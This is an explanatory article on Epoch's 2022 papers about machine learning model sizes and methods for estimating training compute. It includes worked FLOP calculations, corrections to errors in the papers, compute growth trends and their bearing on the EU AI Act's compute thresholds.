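# Epoch's 2022 papers on model sizes and on estimating training compute, co-authored by Tamay Besiroglu

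## The two papers and what they measure

Researchers describe the scale of a machine learning system mainly by its size, which is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, it contains, and its training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic computers did to set those values. In 2022 one group of researchers published a paper on each, both co-authored by Tamay Besiroglu. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, January 2022) explains how to work out a model's training compute when its makers do not give it. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, July 2022) charts the sizes of notable models since the 1950s and points out that few have between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Between the two papers, the group became Epoch (now Epoch AI), an organization that studies trends in machine learning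 and tries to forecast where they lead.

### Authorship

Besiroglu is third of six authors on the July paper, after Pablo Villalobos and Jaime Sevilla and before Lennart Heim, Anson Ho and Marius Hobbhahn. A summary of the January article, posted on January 20 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, lists Sevilla, Heim, Hobbhahn, Besiroglu and Ho. The longer working document adds Villalobos as a sixth author. Besiroglu is fourth on both lists. The web version, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, was later revised at least once, since its opening cites work on scaling that came out in March 2022. Neither paper includes a statement of individual contributions, so the ideas can be credited only to the group, not to Besiroglu in particular.

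The group's February 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues), lists Besiroglu's affiliation as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By July his affiliations were Epoch and MIT. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists him among seven founders, as associate director, but the biographies on that page were updated after 2022, so the title may be more recent. In 2025 he left with two Epoch colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, to start Mechanize, which builds simulated work environments meant to help AI systems learn to do people's jobs.

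### Why anyone wanted the numbers

By 2022 there was good evidence that model size and training compute both track performance. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, had found regular patterns, called scaling laws, in how language models improve with more parameters, data and compute. To learn how much of AI's progress came from scale and how much from better algorithms, researchers needed figures for many models, measured in the same way.

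Developers often did not publish compute figures. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion piece by Epoch in *Communications of the ACM*, found that none of the papers that won awards or honorable mentions at three leading conferences in 2021 (ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS) stated its compute in unambiguous terms, such as a number of operations. NeurIPS encouraged authors to report compute but generally accepted a description of the hardware and training setup. Prize-winning papers are a small and mostly academic sample, so we can't infer much from them about the companies training the biggest models. A reader commenting on Sevilla and colleagues' forum summary complained that the teams behind those models had generally not been forthcoming with compute estimates.

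The magazine piece recommends that authors report the total number of operations in the final training run, and it refers them to the calculator in the January article. Some of its reasons are scientific, since other researchers can use a compute figure to work out what they would need to repeat an experiment. Others are about policy. For instance, regulators could require a special review of any model whose training compute exceeds some threshold, but only if someone can measure that compute.

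In 2022, model sizes were easier to determine than training compute. Villalobos and colleagues note that even when a paper omits the parameter count, a reader can usually work it out from the architecture, whereas compute estimates are more uncertain. Leading developers later stopped releasing architectural details as well, so Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* had to infer the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, from indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its current database, lists both compute and model size among the fields that often need estimating.

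### A network small enough to count by hand

A network with three inputs and two outputs can compute each output by multiplying each input by a number called a weight, adding the products, and then adding a number called the bias. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 2, and the bias is 1, the output is 0.5 − 2 + 6 + 1 = 5.5. Each output has its own three weights and one bias, so the network has six weights and two biases, and its size is eight parameters.

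Computing the outputs from the inputs is called a forward pass. Each output here takes three multiplications and three additions, so the whole forward pass takes 12 floating-point operations (FLOP). "Floating-point" is the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. Real networks also put each output through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and they stack many of these layers. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer table would give 16 FLOP for this layer, because it counts the biases and the simple function separately. The difference is trivial at realistic sizes. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the weights account for 2 million FLOP and everything else for about 2,000. This is why the usual rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter.

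Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change to shrink the network's error. Suppose the right answer for the first output was 4, so the network overshot by 1.5. Multiplying this error by each weight's input gives 1.5 for the first weight, 3 for the second, and 4.5 for the third, so training lowers the third weight most. This calculation takes one multiplication per weight, plus one addition to keep a running total over a batch of examples, or about 12 FLOP again for the six weights. In a deep network, the backward pass takes roughly twice as many FLOP as the forward pass because most layers also have to compute an error for the layer before them.

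Suppose somebody trains the little network on 1,000 examples and goes through all of them ten times. Each example takes 24 FLOP each time, so the training compute is about 240,000 FLOP, ignoring the compute occasionally used to change the weights. That is about a third of the 700,000 FLOP that *Please Report Your Compute* gives for Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958, an early learning machine. The paper gives up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023, almost 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than the Perceptron.

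For a language model, training data is counted in tokens instead of examples. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the model processes it. Training runs a forward and a backward pass over every token, so the amount of text affects training compute as much as the number of parameters does.

In these papers, "training compute" means only the computation used to train the final version of a model. Epoch AI recommends counting pre-training (the long first phase on a large dataset) and fine-tuning (the shorter phase afterwards on a smaller one), but leaving out the trial runs in which researchers settled on a design, partly because hardly anyone reports how much compute those runs used. The figure therefore understates the computation that went into developing a model, by an amount that outsiders mostly cannot know.

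### Units

The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number per second. The literature uses both "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" in either sense. The January working document uses "FLOPs" for the count and "FLOPS" for the speed, and the web version uses clearer notation.

The petaFLOP/s-day is a count of operations, although its name looks like a speed. A machine running at one petaFLOP/s does 10¹⁵ operations every second, so over the 86,400 seconds in a day it does 8.64 × 10¹⁹, which people round to 10²⁰. OpenAI's blog post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) compares the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time to get an amount. The GPT-4 estimate above is about 350,000 petaFLOP/s-days.

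A multiplication followed by an addition is two arithmetic operations, but chips usually do both in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, so some profilers (programs that measure what a model does as it runs) count them as one. Chip makers count two. NVIDIA calculates a chip's peak speed by multiplying its number of cores by its clock rate and doubling the result. One of the January article's two ways of estimating compute starts from these peak speeds, so Epoch AI counts two throughout. If it mixed the two conventions, two estimates of the same training run could differ by a factor of two for that reason alone.

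Size and compute often rise together, but neither reliably indicates the other. Many language models begin with a table that holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. With 30,000 tokens and 1,024 numbers for each, the table adds about 31 million parameters but no arithmetic, because the model only looks entries up. Convolutional layers, long the standard component of image recognition systems, do a lot of arithmetic with few parameters because they apply one small set of weights at every position in a picture. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on any one token, while a dense model uses all of them.

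### The 238 models behind the July paper

The July paper grew out of a dataset that Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón started without Besiroglu. In June 2021 they published Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which covers 139 systems built between 1952 and 2021. They recorded size because it was known to matter for performance and because papers usually gave it or made it easy to estimate. They read through hundreds of technical papers to collect it, thought it quite likely that they had made mistakes, and offered readers five dollars for each one found. They also acknowledged that their selection favored academic work, papers in English, large recent models and whatever they personally found interesting. By February 2022 the dataset had more contributors, and the citation that Sevilla and colleagues request for it lists nine names, with Besiroglu eighth.

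For the July paper Villalobos and colleagues had parameter counts for 238 models. A model could qualify in any of four ways:

- it had more than 1,000 citations;
- its historical importance was widely accepted;
- it improved on the best known performance in a relevant benchmark or task;
- it was in use somewhere important, such as a popular search engine or translation program.

They took only the largest model from each paper and sorted these models into vision, language, games and "other", which covered every domain with fewer than 15 examples.

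These rules affect what the data can show. Papers from 2021 had little time to collect 1,000 citations by mid-2022, so recent models probably qualified mostly by setting records, and record-setting language generation models tended to be very big. The largest-only rule removes smaller versions of the same model, including a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, which matters for any claim that certain sizes are missing. The data also has few models from the early decades. About 80% of the models date from after 2010, and the authors consider the data reliable only for the last decade or so. Their trend line for 1952 to 2018 uses 109 models, compared with 129 for the next four years.

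### The OpenAI post behind the January article

The introduction to the January article acknowledges a predecessor, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote in May 2018. They concluded from 15 systems that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years for the period before 2012.

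Their appendix already contains both methods that the January article teaches. They counted the operations in the model when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise, they worked from the number of chips and the training time, usually assuming that the chips had run at a third of their peak speed. They could use both methods for AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition network, and got 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days. These estimates are much closer to each other than the factor of two or three that they were aiming for. They also checked with the papers' authors for most of the systems, which an outsider working from a published description often cannot do.

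Sevilla and colleagues mostly added the detail that lets others repeat the exercise. They supplied the table of operation counts for common kinds of layer, a closer analysis of the backward pass, and average chip speeds for each year from 2012 to 2021, for use when a paper does not name its hardware.

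## Two ways to estimate training compute

Outsiders have two ways to estimate how much compute went into a model. Operation counting works from the model's design and the amount of data it processed. The GPU-time method works from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI training.)

### Operation counting

A network's training compute is the cost of one forward and one backward pass, multiplied by the number of examples and by the number of epochs, which are complete trips through the dataset. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so Epoch AI's article simplifies this to:

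training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × examples × epochs

The "example" has to match the forward pass. If the forward-pass figure is for one token, we have to count tokens, not sentences.

Some papers give the number of operations in a forward pass, which makes the calculation easy. OpenAI's 2018 post uses the example of ResNet, an image recognition network that takes 11.4 billion multiply-adds per image. Doubling that number converts it to FLOP, and tripling the result accounts for the backward pass. Multiplying by 1.2 million images and 128 epochs then gives about 1.05 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

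More often we have to work out the compute for a forward pass from the architecture. A fully connected layer links each of its N inputs to each of its M outputs. Each connection requires one multiplication and one addition, so the layer takes about 2 × N × M FLOP per forward pass.

The backward pass does two calculations of that size. It works out how the weights should change and how much each output of the layer below contributed to the error. In the small network from the previous section, the first output overshot by 1.5, and its weights were 0.5, −1 and 2. If the second output was exactly right, the errors passed down are 1.5 times each weight, or 0.75, −1.5 and 3. If both outputs were wrong, the error passed to each input would be the sum of the contributions from both. Either way, this second calculation takes another multiplication and addition per connection. Each connection therefore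 takes 2 FLOP in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass.

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla looked for exceptions to the 2:1 ratio in a 2021 post that is now on Epoch AI's site. The first layer of a network has no layer below it, so its ratio is 1:1. Updating the weights also takes compute, about 2 FLOP per weight with the simplest training algorithm. The update happens once per batch, so it matters only if batches are tiny. In a fully connected network that trains on one example at a time, it can raise the ratio to 3:1. Adam, a popular but more elaborate algorithm, takes about 18 FLOP per weight, but with 25,000 tokens in a batch, that is less than a thousandth of a FLOP per weight per token.

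Hobbhahn and Sevilla produced these exceptions on purpose. In a network with 150,528 inputs and nearly all its weights in the first layer, the ratio approached 1:1 as batches grew. In a network with a single input, it started near 3:1 and fell to 2:1. These are odd networks, and even for them the multiplier in the formula would be two or four instead of three. Hobbhahn and Sevilla didn't entirely trust the software they used for the measurements, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) had already derived the factor of three in the same way.

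Two appendices of the January article still multiply by 3.5, apparently because of an older estimate of the ratio. Anyone who copies those formulas will get a result about 17% too high. One of the appendices is about dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout usually doesn't save compute, because the chip still carries out the multiplications with zeros.

### From connections to parameters

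In a fully connected layer, every weight serves exactly one connection, so we can count parameters instead. Language models consist mostly of such layers, which they apply to every token. That gives the usual shortcut for a dense language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the model trains on the same text twice, those tokens count twice.

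Kaplan and colleagues used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) but left out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) counts every operation, including those for the embeddings, and reports only very small differences from the rule.

The shortcut leaves out the arithmetic that the attention mechanism uses to compare each token with others in the text, because these comparisons have no parameters of their own. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, ignores them because they typically make up less than 10% of the total for the models it covers. But they grow with the length of the text. According to *CWM* (2025), they add 6 × context length × width FLOP per token in each layer, where the width is how many numbers represent a token. A standard layer has about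 12 × width² weights, so the ratio of this extra compute to the shortcut's figure is about context length ÷ (12 × width). With a width of 8,192, that is about 4% for a context of 4,096 tokens. For a context of 131,072 tokens it is 133%, so the shortcut would miss more than half of the compute.

Connections and parameters can also differ in number, and then Epoch AI recommends counting connections. For example, a convolutional layer might slide 64 filters over an image of 56 by 56 positions, with each filter covering 3 by 3 positions in 64 channels. The layer has about 37,000 weights but uses each of them 3,136 times per image, so a forward pass takes about 231 million FLOP, compared with the 74,000 you would get by counting two FLOP per parameter.

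Embeddings cause the opposite error, because looking them up takes no arithmetic. The embedding table hardly matters in a large model, where it is a small share of the parameters. It can matter in a small model, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) cites earlier work that found a systematic bias in small models when researchers ignored embeddings altogether. Many models also use the same table to turn their final result into a prediction of the next token. That step multiplies by every weight in the table, so it does take 2 FLOP per parameter.

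For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should use only the active parameters. If a model has 100 billion parameters but uses 10 billion on each token, using the total makes the estimate ten times too high. A reader of the authors' forum summary named this as one of the two biggest remaining sources of error, along with utilization rates. In its current documentation, Epoch AI says to count only the connections in the active experts, which is possible only if the developer discloses how many there are.

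### GPU time

The other method needs no knowledge of the architecture:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate

Papers often combine the first two terms into GPU-days, so four chips running for five days make 20 GPU-days. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet and depends on the number format. Chips can store a number in 32 bits (FP32) or, less precisely, in 16 (FP16 or bfloat16), and they calculate much faster with 16. NVIDIA (2019) lists 15.7 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 for one version of its V100 chip, and 125 trillion for the chip's tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices, usually in FP16. Using the wrong figure would change the estimate by a factor of about eight.

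If a paper doesn't give the number format, Epoch AI suggests guessing from the date and the developer. Work from before 2019 rarely used FP16, so Epoch defaults to FP32 for it. For a big model from a company, Epoch assumes one of the faster 16-bit formats, because companies have engineers to set it up and a strong reason to save money. Epoch also asked a few PhD students, most of whom had not actively tried to optimize their training.

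If a paper doesn't name the chip, the article uses its yearly averages, unless there is another clue, such as Google's tendency to use its own chips. The FP32 average rises from 1.58 trillion FLOP/s in 2012 to 64.7 trillion in 2021. But the averages come from only 35 publications, or three or four a year, so they are erratic. The average goes up sevenfold between 2018 and 2019 and then drops in 2020. I would be wary of any estimate based on these averages.

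The 2017 model worked through below used chips that peaked at about 10.6 trillion FLOP/s. Using that year's average of 5.8 trillion instead would cut the estimate almost in half.

The last term, the utilization rate, is the hardest to estimate. Chips fall short of their peak because data often arrives from memory more slowly than they can process it, chips working together sit idle until others finish, and some work doesn't divide evenly among a chip's circuits. Utilization is lower for large models because they don't fit into one chip's memory. Epoch AI therefore recommends assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, though it says in its forum summary that it is uncertain which rate is best.

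The rates they collected include 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's language model LaMDA, so a default of 30% would overstate GPT-3's compute by a fifth and understate LaMDA's by almost half. They also cite 43% to 52% from *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), but those rates include repeated work. To save memory, the developers discarded intermediate results and recomputed them with a second forward pass, which raised the count from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Without the repeated pass, the rates are about 32% to 39%, much closer to the 30% default. Epoch AI's documentation now gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs.

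The article's example is Image GPT, a 2020 model that completes pictures pixel by pixel. OpenAI says the iGPT-L version trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days. Assuming FP16 and 30% utilization, the compute is 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion FLOP/s × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is probably too high. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues report that the model has 1.36 billion parameters and trained for a million steps on 128 images per step, with either 1,024 or 2,304 pixels per image. Each pixel works like a token, so the shortcut gives 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for the smaller images and 2.4 × 10²¹ for the larger ones. With the V100's FP32 speed, the GPU-time method gives 1.0 × 10²¹. The model may have trained in FP32, or it may have used the tensor cores very inefficiently. We can't tell which, because OpenAI's post gives neither the number format nor the image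 size behind the 2,500 days.

### The 2017 Transformer, both ways

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models since. The larger model in the paper had 213 million parameters and translated between languages. It had a six-layer encoder to read the source sentence and a six-layer decoder to write the translation. Training took 300,000 steps, each with about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens, for a total of about 7.5 billion source-target pairs. Each pair goes through the whole network once, so counting all the parameters for each of the 15 billion tokens would double the estimate of training compute.

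Each attention layer has 16 heads, which make their comparisons in parallel. As Vaswani and colleagues define the weights, each head takes all 1,024 of a token's numbers as input and starts by turning them into three lists of 64. This takes 1,024 × 192 multiplications. The head then uses 20 × 128 to compare tokens (assuming sentences of 20 tokens) and 64 × 1,024 to produce its output. Doubling for the additions and multiplying by 16 heads gives 8.5 million FLOP. Epoch AI's article gets 2.6 million because it sets the input width of a head to 64, a sixteenth of the correct width.

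| Part of the model | How many | FLOP each, input width 64 | FLOP each, input width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | 18 | 2.6 million | 8.5 million |
| Feed-forward layer | 12 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Output layer | 1 | 61.4 million | 61.4 million |
| Forward pass, per pair of tokens | | 309 million | 415 million |

Tripling the totals and multiplying by 7.5 billion gives the article's 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (after rounding) for the narrow heads and 9.3 × 10¹⁸ for the full-width ones. The article also assumes a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, but the English–German model used roughly 37,000, which makes the count 9.7 × 10¹⁸. The shortcut, 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸.

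Epoch AI's documentation still contains the mistake, but a second one nearly cancels its effect on the model's calculated size. The documentation uses the same narrow heads in this calculation, which leaves out 53 million parameters. It also counts three separate vocabulary tables, although the model uses one table for all three purposes, and this adds 61 million. The result is close to the published 213 million, so the check appears to succeed. With full-width heads and a single table of 37,000 tokens, the size is 214 million.

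The GPU-time method starts with the model's training time, which was 3.5 days on eight P100 chips. NVIDIA gives a single-precision peak of 10.6 trillion FLOP/s for the faster version of the chip, so at full speed the eight chips would have done 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The estimate is 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at 30% utilization and 1.0 × 10¹⁹ at 40%. The paper doesn't specify which version was used. NVIDIA gives a peak of 9.3 trillion FLOP/s for the slower one, and using that figure would lower both estimates by 12%.

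EleutherAI, a research group, combines the two methods in one equation: the chips' actual speed multiplied by the training time equals 6 × parameters × tokens. We can therefore also use a count to calculate the utilization rate. Here, 9.3 × 10¹⁸ divided by 2.56 × 10¹⁹ is 36%, between the two recommended values. Vaswani and colleagues' own estimate was much higher, at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, because they assumed that each chip sustained 9.5 trillion FLOP/s. That is 90% of the faster version's peak and above the slower version's peak.

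### Why the authors prefer to count

Epoch AI recommends operation counting whenever there is enough information, because utilization is hard to estimate. In the Transformer example, all the important inputs to the count come from the paper, while the GPU-time estimate changes by a third depending on the default chosen. Epoch suggests using both methods where possible, as a check, and says the results tend to be within a factor of two of each other. Counting also makes models easier to compare. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the shortcut instead of measured GPU time so that differences in implementation don't affect the figures.

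In principle, anyone able to run the model could use a profiler instead of either method. Hobbhahn tried several profilers on 13 image recognition networks, using a P100 GPU. Some counted the forward pass correctly but couldn't handle the backward pass. An NVIDIA tool covered both, but it missed some operations and counted others more than once, in one case 16 times. Its count for a batch of 64 images should have been 64 times its count for one image, but this was not always the case.

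After Hobbhahn removed the duplicates, the backward pass came out at about twice the compute of the forward pass, and most utilization rates were between 30% and 75%. Two networks still had rates around 4%, probably because the profiler miscounted one type of layer. When a reader suggested checking the formulas against exact counts from open models, one of the authors replied that this had been surprisingly hard and that "Profilers are surprisingly buggy." The tools may be better now. Hobbhahn later told another reader that several projects had tried to improve them, but that he hadn't retested them.

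## How accurate the estimates are and how they were used later

Because the profilers were unreliable, Epoch AI had no measured totals to compare with the estimates in its January article. It compared the two methods with each other instead. For the few models with enough published detail for both, the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most.

Heim and Sevilla, two of Besiroglu's co-authors, later helped write *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. In a larger comparison of 23 models, it reports an average gap of about 1.4 times, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

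Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than a match with a measured total. Both methods rely on the developer's description of the training run, so an omission there can make both estimates wrong. They also aren't always independent, because developers often calculate utilization from an operation count, and putting that rate into the GPU-time formula just gives the same count back. The comparison is more informative when the utilization rate is a guess.

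### Repeating the check on DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about V3, its December 2024 language model, for outsiders to try both methods. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on each token. Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H800 chips. The shortcut gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

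The H800 has the same peak speed as NVIDIA's H100, which Erben and colleagues put at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. But DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers (FP8), which roughly doubles the peak.

| Number format | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilization implied by the count | GPU-time estimate at 30% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 10¹⁵ | 34% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ (12% below the count) |
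| 8-bit | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 17% | 5.8 × 10²⁴ (75% above the count) |

The January article recommends assuming the fastest format for a big company's model. That is the right format here, but it gives the worse estimate because the 30% default is based on 16-bit training runs.

V3 is also a good test of a point about mixtures of experts that readers of Epoch AI's forum summary raised, and that Epoch agreed was worth looking into. If we wrongly used all 671 billion parameters, the count would be 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times what the chips could have done at their full 8-bit speed. The error is large, but easy to catch if the developer publishes its GPU-hours.

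Another reader pointed out that custom chips, such as Google's, are hard to compare with ordinary GPUs. The authors didn't expect this to change much, since the same formula works with any chip's effective speed, but they thought the utilization rate might be hard to find. The reader suggested calibrating the method with MLPerf, a set of standardized speed tests. One author had already collected the MLPerf data and hoped somebody would use it.

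### A mistake in a worked example

The January article demonstrates operation counting on a hypothetical network that processes sequences of images. Each image is 400 by 400 pixels with five channels. A convolutional layer slides 16 5-by-5-pixel filters over each image, two pixels at a time. The result goes to an LSTM, a layer that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory.

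The article's worked example for a convolutional layer gives 1.024 × 10¹² FLOP per image, which is 6,400 times too high. According to the article's own table, such a layer takes about 2 × K² × C × H × W × D ÷ S² FLOP, where K is the width of a filter, C the number of channels, H and W the image's height and width, D the number of filters, and S the step size. For the layer in the example, that is 2 × 25 × 5 × 400 × 400 × 16 ÷ 4, or 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP per image. The example uses H² × W² instead of K² × H × W, as if every filter were as large as the whole image.

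The mistake also makes the LSTM seem negligible in the article, although it takes about 1.3 × 10⁹ FLOP per image, eight times as much as the convolution. If we add the two layers, triple the sum to include the backward pass and multiply by 2.56 million images, the training compute is about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The article's total is 7.86 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 700 times as much.

Epoch AI's database documentation has the H² × W² formula in its own table of layers. The database entries may still be correct, since whoever made an estimate may have taken the count from another source. A GPU-time estimate would quickly expose an error this big in a real model, but an invented network has no GPU time to check against.

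### How fast training compute has grown

In February 2022, a month after the article, Sevilla and colleagues used its methods in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covers 123 models. To allow for errors, they recalculated their trends 1,000 times. Each time, they randomly resampled the data and multiplied every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. They chose that range because the two methods had agreed to within a factor of two.

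The range may be too narrow. In a footnote to their web summary, Sevilla and colleagues say they often assumed a utilization rate of 10%, while the article's defaults are 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. They also often had to guess the chip from the year of publication. They had received few corrections to the public dataset, so they expected mistakes in the calculations to be a significant source of error.

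They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). After that it doubled about every six months. They also found a separate group of very large models from late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. Compute for this group started far higher but doubled only every ten months.

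| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | Largest training runs | 2012–2018 | 12× |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Ten largest at any time | 2018–2024 | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026) | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× |

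OpenAI's estimate of much faster growth, with compute doubling every 3.4 months, fits the period it covered. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their own data to September 2012 through December 2017, they got a similar doubling time of 3.7 months. Either growth slowed afterwards, or OpenAI had mixed ordinary models with the first of the very large ones. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation, but they weren't confident in the distinction between ordinary and very large models, because they had first picked out the large ones by eye and then set a cutoff to match.

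Their slower trend for large models did not last. The trend line reached about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022. Growing 2.3-fold a year, it would have reached only 1.4 × 10²⁵ by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 35 times as much. We'd expect a record-holder to be above the average for large models, but not by such a large factor.

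The 2024 update had three times as many compute estimates and defined frontier models more simply, as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out. It recommended summarizing recent growth as a factor of four to five per year.

Random errors hardly affect such trends. Suppose 100 models are spread evenly over 12 years, and each estimate is randomly three times too high or three times too low, an error of 0.48 orders of magnitude. The typical error in the fitted growth rate is 0.48 divided by the square root of the number of models (10) and by the standard deviation of their dates (about 3.5 years), or 0.014 orders of magnitude a year. If the true growth rate were 4 times a year, the fitted rate would typically be between 3.9 and 4.1.

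Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, but they do little harm if they stay constant. If every estimate is a third of the true value, the trend line is lower but its slope is the same. Errors that change over time are more worrying because they distort the slope. If the assumed utilization rate was right in 2012 but only a third of the true rate by 2022, the estimates would understate growth by about 10% a year.

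### How certain the figure for one model is

Epoch's database has grown to more than 3,700 models. Epoch gives each entry one of three confidence levels, which correspond to 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch bases the level on the least certain of the model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more accurate than its label indicates.

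Epoch still rates an estimate "confident" if it has to guess a utilization rate between 30% and 50%. Its example of a "likely" estimate is the one for MedBERT, a medical language model. MedBERT's developers said only that they had trained it on one V100 for a week, without giving the number format or saying whether they used the chip's tensor cores. Those details could change the result by a factor of four.

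OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size, data or hardware, so Epoch's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP depends on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of training. The documentation gives it as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, the error band for speculative estimates runs from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP here, though the lower end seems too low to me. Erben and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100s. If each ran at 30% of its peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven weeks. Most of the doubt is about whether the reports are right.

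When developers publish too little for either method, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known. It then reads off how much compute would normally produce the unknown model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Newer models tend to score higher with the same compute because of better algorithms and data, so for leading 2024 models Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

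To test this method, Epoch AI held out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error in its published examples was for DeepSeek-V2, estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.0 × 10²⁴. Because the method assumes a relationship between compute and performance, its estimates can't provide independent evidence that compute improves performance, and Epoch recommends leaving them out of any study of that question.

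Epoch used all three methods to look for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025 it had found 33, but it rated only nine of those estimates as high-precision, and it couldn't confidently rule out another 22 models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is on the list at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, estimated from benchmarks. If that estimate is too high by the average error, a factor of 2.2, the true figure is about 7 × 10²⁴ and the model should not be on the list. An error like this would not visibly change a growth trend, but it could put a model on the wrong side of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also a threshold in European law.

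### The European Commission's thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The indicative test is whether the model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch had identified at least 201 models that used this much compute and another 126 that might have.

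Developers may estimate their compute from hardware or from architecture, using the same formulas as the January article. They may also use another method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. This margin is much tighter than Epoch's "confident" band, but developers know their own token counts and utilization rates.

Even so, the assumed utilization can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s. With a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilization, its training compute is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the lower threshold. At 40% utilization, the January article's default for this kind of model, it would be 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold.

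The Commission's annex on training compute cites Kaplan and colleagues for the shortcut and doesn't cite the January article, so it doesn't show that the Commission took its methods from Epoch. There is an indirect connection through a study by Erben and colleagues, which cites the article. The study came out of a pool of experts that the Commission's research centre had assembled, and the Commission says it considered advice from that pool.

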